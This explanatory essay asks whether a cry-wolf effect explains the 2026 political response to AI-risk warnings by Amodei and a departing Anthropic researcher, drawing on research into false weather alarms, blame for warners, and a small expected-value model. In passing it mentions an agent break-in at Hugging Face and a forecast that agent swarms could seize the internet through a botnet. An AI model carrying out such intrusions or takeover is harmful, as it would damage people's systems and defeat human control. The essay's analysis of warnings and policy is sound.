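Five weeks before Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. President Trump called the danger a hoax, and by early December Congress had passed no new law. One explanation is that officials had heard too many warnings and stopped listening. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people become less willing to heed a warning after earlier ones seemed false. But much of Washington's reaction had other causes, and research on false alarms gives only a rough idea of how strong the effect is.

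### A resignation and an essay

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity in the company, where he had worked for four months. Several current employees, including the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026).

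Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session. But the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the midterm elections. Many Democrats were already describing AI as an issue to take up in 2027.

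That Saturday Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

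Amodei proposed limiting the pace of AI progress without stopping it. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Altman endorsed the idea within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed its direction. Amodei wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about safety from the weak models of the time.

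### What Washington did

*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that on Sunday, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen. On Monday he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) adds that he likened the warnings to those about climate change and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Also on Monday, he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a podcast interview, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI.

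Members of Congress who wanted a law disagreed on which one. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would leave the industry to police itself, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026). Some legislators doubted that Congress could pass anything. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, based his doubt on Congress's record, not on whether the warnings were true, and listed election security and the federal budget as earlier failures. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" he asked, as quoted in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

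On September 29, Trump and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day never to stifle AI's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

He also set up a task force on "super intelligence", the term he prefers to artificial intelligence, and gave it 120 days. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes rival camps around it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles had encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary tests that the Commerce Department runs on new models. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, a co-chair, argued that a fixed set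 of rules could soon be out of date and have unintended effects.

Amodei (2026) tried again on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still opposed a general pause. Sacks replied that the plan was "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

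That objection would be much weaker against a law that covered only the largest developers, as several state laws do. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A law that satisfied Sacks on this point would not cover those models.

Officials sometimes respond to a lab's warning, as they did in April when Anthropic announced Mythos. That warning was about software flaws that banks and software makers could start fixing the same week. In September Amodei asked the government to restrain an industry that Trump wanted to speed up.

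### Disbelief and distrust

Some officials doubted that AI could be so dangerous. Others accepted that it might be, but doubted that the companies should say what to do about it. New evidence about AI could persuade officials who doubted the danger, but it would do little to persuade those who distrusted Amodei.

Trump and Huang doubted the danger. So did an unnamed senior House Democrat, who told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The Democrat's remark comes closest to the cry-wolf effect, although the Democrat named no prediction that had failed. Trump compared the alarm with the earlier one over climate change, but he had called climate change a hoax for years, so his disbelief did not come from heeding a warning that proved false.

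Dave Karpf, a media scholar who studies technology executives' manifestos, accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that it came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expected evaluators with desks at Anthropic either to earn far less than the staff and end up applying for jobs there, or to draw large salaries from the company's own backers. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the company collapsed in fraud. His distrust of Amodei led him to want government enforcement, and so stricter rules than Amodei had asked for.

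Writers on the left and right voiced similar suspicions. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the labs might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, wrote from the right that industry did not need to capture these regulations because it had originated them.

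The companies' conduct in May gave critics better grounds for suspicion. 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* summarises an October letter to the administration in which the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal cited press reports about an early draft of Trump's testing order. The draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation of the most capable models, then 75 days of testing with selected users, and would have let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The senators wrote that officials made the scheme voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for government help to slow the industry.

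Amodei could answer that his view had changed, since he dated his two reasons to the summer, and that a company can oppose one draft without opposing regulation. Anthropic had also recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in this industry, though much less than Karpf was asking for.

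Trump criticised AI leaders' business sense, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. People usually give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests, so the leaders' support for such regulation could also make their warning more credible. Sacks avoided that inference by denying that regulation would hurt the large labs.

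In a letter to Amodei on October 5, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Moreno put at close to $2 trillion. He quoted Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and Amodei's of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He called such talk "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing'*), but did not argue in the letter that either estimate was wrong.

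The two positions Moreno quoted are compatible. Amodei holds that the size of the danger depends on who builds AI and how, so someone who agrees could reasonably invest in the company they consider most careful. It is harder to see how Anthropic could justify that valuation to investors while also leading a slowdown.

By late October the complaint had spread. Curi reported that lawmakers thought AI executives alternated too often between promises of prosperity and warnings of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said he could hardly imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Amodei's essays follow this pattern, opening with the diseases AI might cure. People who share his fears dislike it too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls these openings the most frustrating thing about the essays.

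The response to the warnings split largely along party lines, which looks more like the effect of elite cues than of accumulated false alarms. If repetition had worn out the audience, Democrats should have tired of the warnings too. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that leading Democrats again demanded restrictions on November 25, after Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest models unsafe to release. Republican leaders had been unmoved from the first week. Some Republicans did not follow Trump's lead, including Luna and Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation into OpenAI.

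### False alarms about the weather

The best evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can count the false alarms. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are followed by no tornado in the area warned. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, after controlling for other differences between them, tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the local share of false alarms, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

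Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, and surveys about behaviour have produced conflicting results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of the warnings, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual false alarm rate in their county. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

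In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes threatened them in the summer of 1996. They found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second storm, even though evacuating disrupts a household far more than an hour in the basement, and a false alarm might therefore be expected to annoy people more.

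Laboratory experiments allow researchers to change the false-alarm rate and nothing else. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computer gave advice, with more false alarms for some groups than for others. Participants who received more false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions, but the effect was small, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Participants who were told the probability of freezing followed the advice more and made better decisions.

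These studies suggest that people forgive many false alarms from a forecaster they consider honest, but the studies don't show how people treat warnings from a company with something to sell. Households also learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, while nobody will know for years whether Coxon was right.

### The fear of blame

People may also withhold warnings to protect their reputations in case they are accused of crying wolf. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies of this effect with 5,342 people. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend a $10 billion vaccine programme that would be wasted if the virus never came. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 5.25 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they could not.

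People feared criticism more when they warned about unlikely dangers. Another study compared a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people and one with a 99% chance of killing a million. The expected deaths are about equal, yet participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to hide their identity when warning about the unlikely storm. In a survey of 500 AI researchers, worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for warnings about an unlikely but severe AI risk and 2.96 for a likely but less severe one, though the researchers had judged both equally important to prepare for.

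Participants had some reason to worry, since even judges and lawyers in the study rated the same warning as less justified when the danger did not occur. People were more willing to speak if somebody else already had, which may help explain why Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him within days. Audiences were also kinder to mistaken warners who had said at the start that the danger was unlikely.

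The scenarios were hypothetical, and they tested how reluctant people are to warn and how much blame warners attract, not whether an audience ignores the next warning. The findings still complicate the charge that the industry is addicted to alarm. If many researchers keep quiet about unlikely dangers, the public hears mostly from people who are unusually certain or unusually indifferent to blame, and may assume they are typical.

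### Trust in AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. In surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center between 2023 and 2025, summarised in ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, AI scientists averaged 2.97 on a five-point scale for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general. AI scientists scored lowest on whether their work avoids unintended consequences, with 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025. Climate scientists scored 2.99 on the same question.

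The unintended-consequences result suggests that people still believed warnings about AI, despite the low score. Respondents distrusted AI scientists largely because they thought the research was dangerous, which is also the point of the warnings. Polls of the general public likewise show widespread concern about AI. A voter with these concerns might, like Karpf, support strict regulation but refuse to let Amodei write it.

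In surveys, political ideology explained 2% to 7% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. The surveys ended well before Trump linked AI and climate in September 2026. If Republicans follow him, opinion about AI scientists may come to resemble opinion about climate scientists, whether or not the predictions come true.

Neither the trust surveys nor the studies of false alarms tracked how legislators responded to repeated warnings of an unprecedented catastrophe, so they can't show whether a failed prediction about AI one year would make Congress ignore a better one the next.

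### GPT-2 and the search for failed predictions

The usual example of a false alarm about AI is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company published only a small version at first, saying it was holding back the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. Headlines described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. Two days after the August release, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model. In November OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

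OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It had not predicted a disaster. The public lost very little from the nine-month delay, and the abuses OpenAI feared came later, with better models. But "OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous" is shorter and funnier than the correction. Because Amodei co-authored the paper, people who dismiss Anthropic's warnings can present GPT-2 as his first false alarm.

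At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because new systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". A supporter of AI safety work then searched for specific predictions that had since been disproved and found none. The search was informal and relied partly on a Twitter request that fewer than 10,000 people saw, many of them probably sympathetic. But anyone with a good example had an incentive to share it, and the critics who made the charge had not cited one either.

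The search found some proposals that looked excessive in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, recommended strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 arithmetic operations, arguing that they might pose an existential risk if badly misaligned. Meta had already published a model above that threshold. Recommending a precaution is different from predicting what will happen without it, but audiences rarely keep the two apart, so a threshold set too low can damage credibility almost as much as a failed forecast.

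Many warnings about AI also can't be proven wrong for a long time. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. Other prominent people who worry about AI decline to give dates. Distant or missing dates protect forecasters from the charge of crying wolf, but also keep them from earning much trust. The person who ran the search conceded that the charge would be fair if AI capable of taking power from humanity had not appeared within ten years.

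Amodei has been more specific, estimating that a swarm able to take over the internet could exist between March and September 2027. He wrote that it "could be capable" of this, so he would not be refuted if no takeover happened in 2027, though critics would probably say he had been. Evaluators could test the capability claim on simulated networks, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos, without waiting for an attack.

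A successful warning can also look false afterwards. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year and would have misread 2000. When January 1 passed quietly, many people concluded the danger had been imaginary. If companies slow down and no swarm attacks the internet, people may conclude the same about Amodei's warning.

### When a warning is worth giving

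The argument for tolerating false alarms rests on arithmetic. If a wolf would do a hundred times as much harm as the villagers suffer by turning out to chase it off, they gain on balance by answering every alarm, as long as there are fewer than 99 false alarms for each real one. On this view the village should expect most alarms to be false and should not punish the boy for them, provided he is honest, which he was not in the fable.

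The argument assumes that people will keep responding to warnings. Amodei (2026), who wants warnings heeded, has made the opposing case. He criticised sensationalistic social media accounts in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and wrote that a backlash against the alarm of 2023 and 2024 had been inevitable. He also thought the backlash was badly timed, because the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right, early alarms left less attention for later, better-founded ones.

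Suppose that responding to a warning causes a loss of 1 unit, that an unprevented disaster causes a loss of 100, and that a response always prevents the disaster. If the chance of a real threat is p, responding avoids an expected loss of 100p and causes a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%.

Suppose that stronger evidence will later justify a second warning, about a disaster with a 50% chance. If officials are certain to act on it, that warning is worth 50 − 1 = 49. Suppose also that each false alarm cuts the chance that they will act on the next warning by a fraction d. The early warning is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from reduced credibility is (1 − p) × d × 49. The early warning is worth giving only if 100p − 1 is larger than this loss. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to ten early warnings, each with a 3% chance of being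 right.

| Heed lost after each false alarm (d) | Lowest chance that justifies one early warning | Net result of ten early warnings at 3% each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Gain of 20 |
| 2% | 2.0% | Gain of 9.6 |
| 10% | 5.6% | Loss of 18.2 |

If false alarms didn't make people pay less attention to warnings, each of the ten warnings would gain 2 units. If each false alarm reduces the remaining attention by a tenth, the ten together gain about 13 units but reduce the value of the later warning by about 31, a net loss of about 18.

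High stakes don't by themselves justify an alarm over a tiny chance of disaster, though some people argue that they do in the case of AI. If a later warning would concern an equally terrible disaster, the harm from lost credibility grows with the stakes. With d at 10% and a disaster a million times as costly as the response, the early warning is still justified only if the chance of disaster is at least about 4.8%. High stakes justify a warning at a tiny probability only when there will be no second opportunity to warn, or when the early response can do something that a later one could not. Coxon and Amodei both seem to believe that time is short, which would justify them in speaking at a lower probability than someone who expects decades of further evidence.

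Officials in Washington also disagree about how much harm a response would do, which the example treats as settled. An official who thinks that slowing down would hand the lead to China might put that harm at 20 units rather than 1. That official would need a chance above 20% before acting, and could decline to act on Hubinger's 10% without disputing it. More warnings of catastrophe cannot settle this disagreement. Trump relied partly on this kind of reasoning when he argued that limits on AI would help China.

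Nobody has measured d for AI. The weather research suggests that it is small when the source is honest and has no stake in the response, which would put AI warnings near the top of the table. Washington's distrust of lab chiefs suggests that d is larger for them, so a government tester or an academic may lose less credibility by giving the same warning.

Stating the odds might also help. It improved people's decisions about salting roads, and in experiments by Caviola and colleagues it reduced the blame for people whose warnings proved wrong. But those audiences had no quarrel with the speaker. When Hubinger and Amodei gave odds, Moreno quoted them as evidence that the two men were spreading panic.
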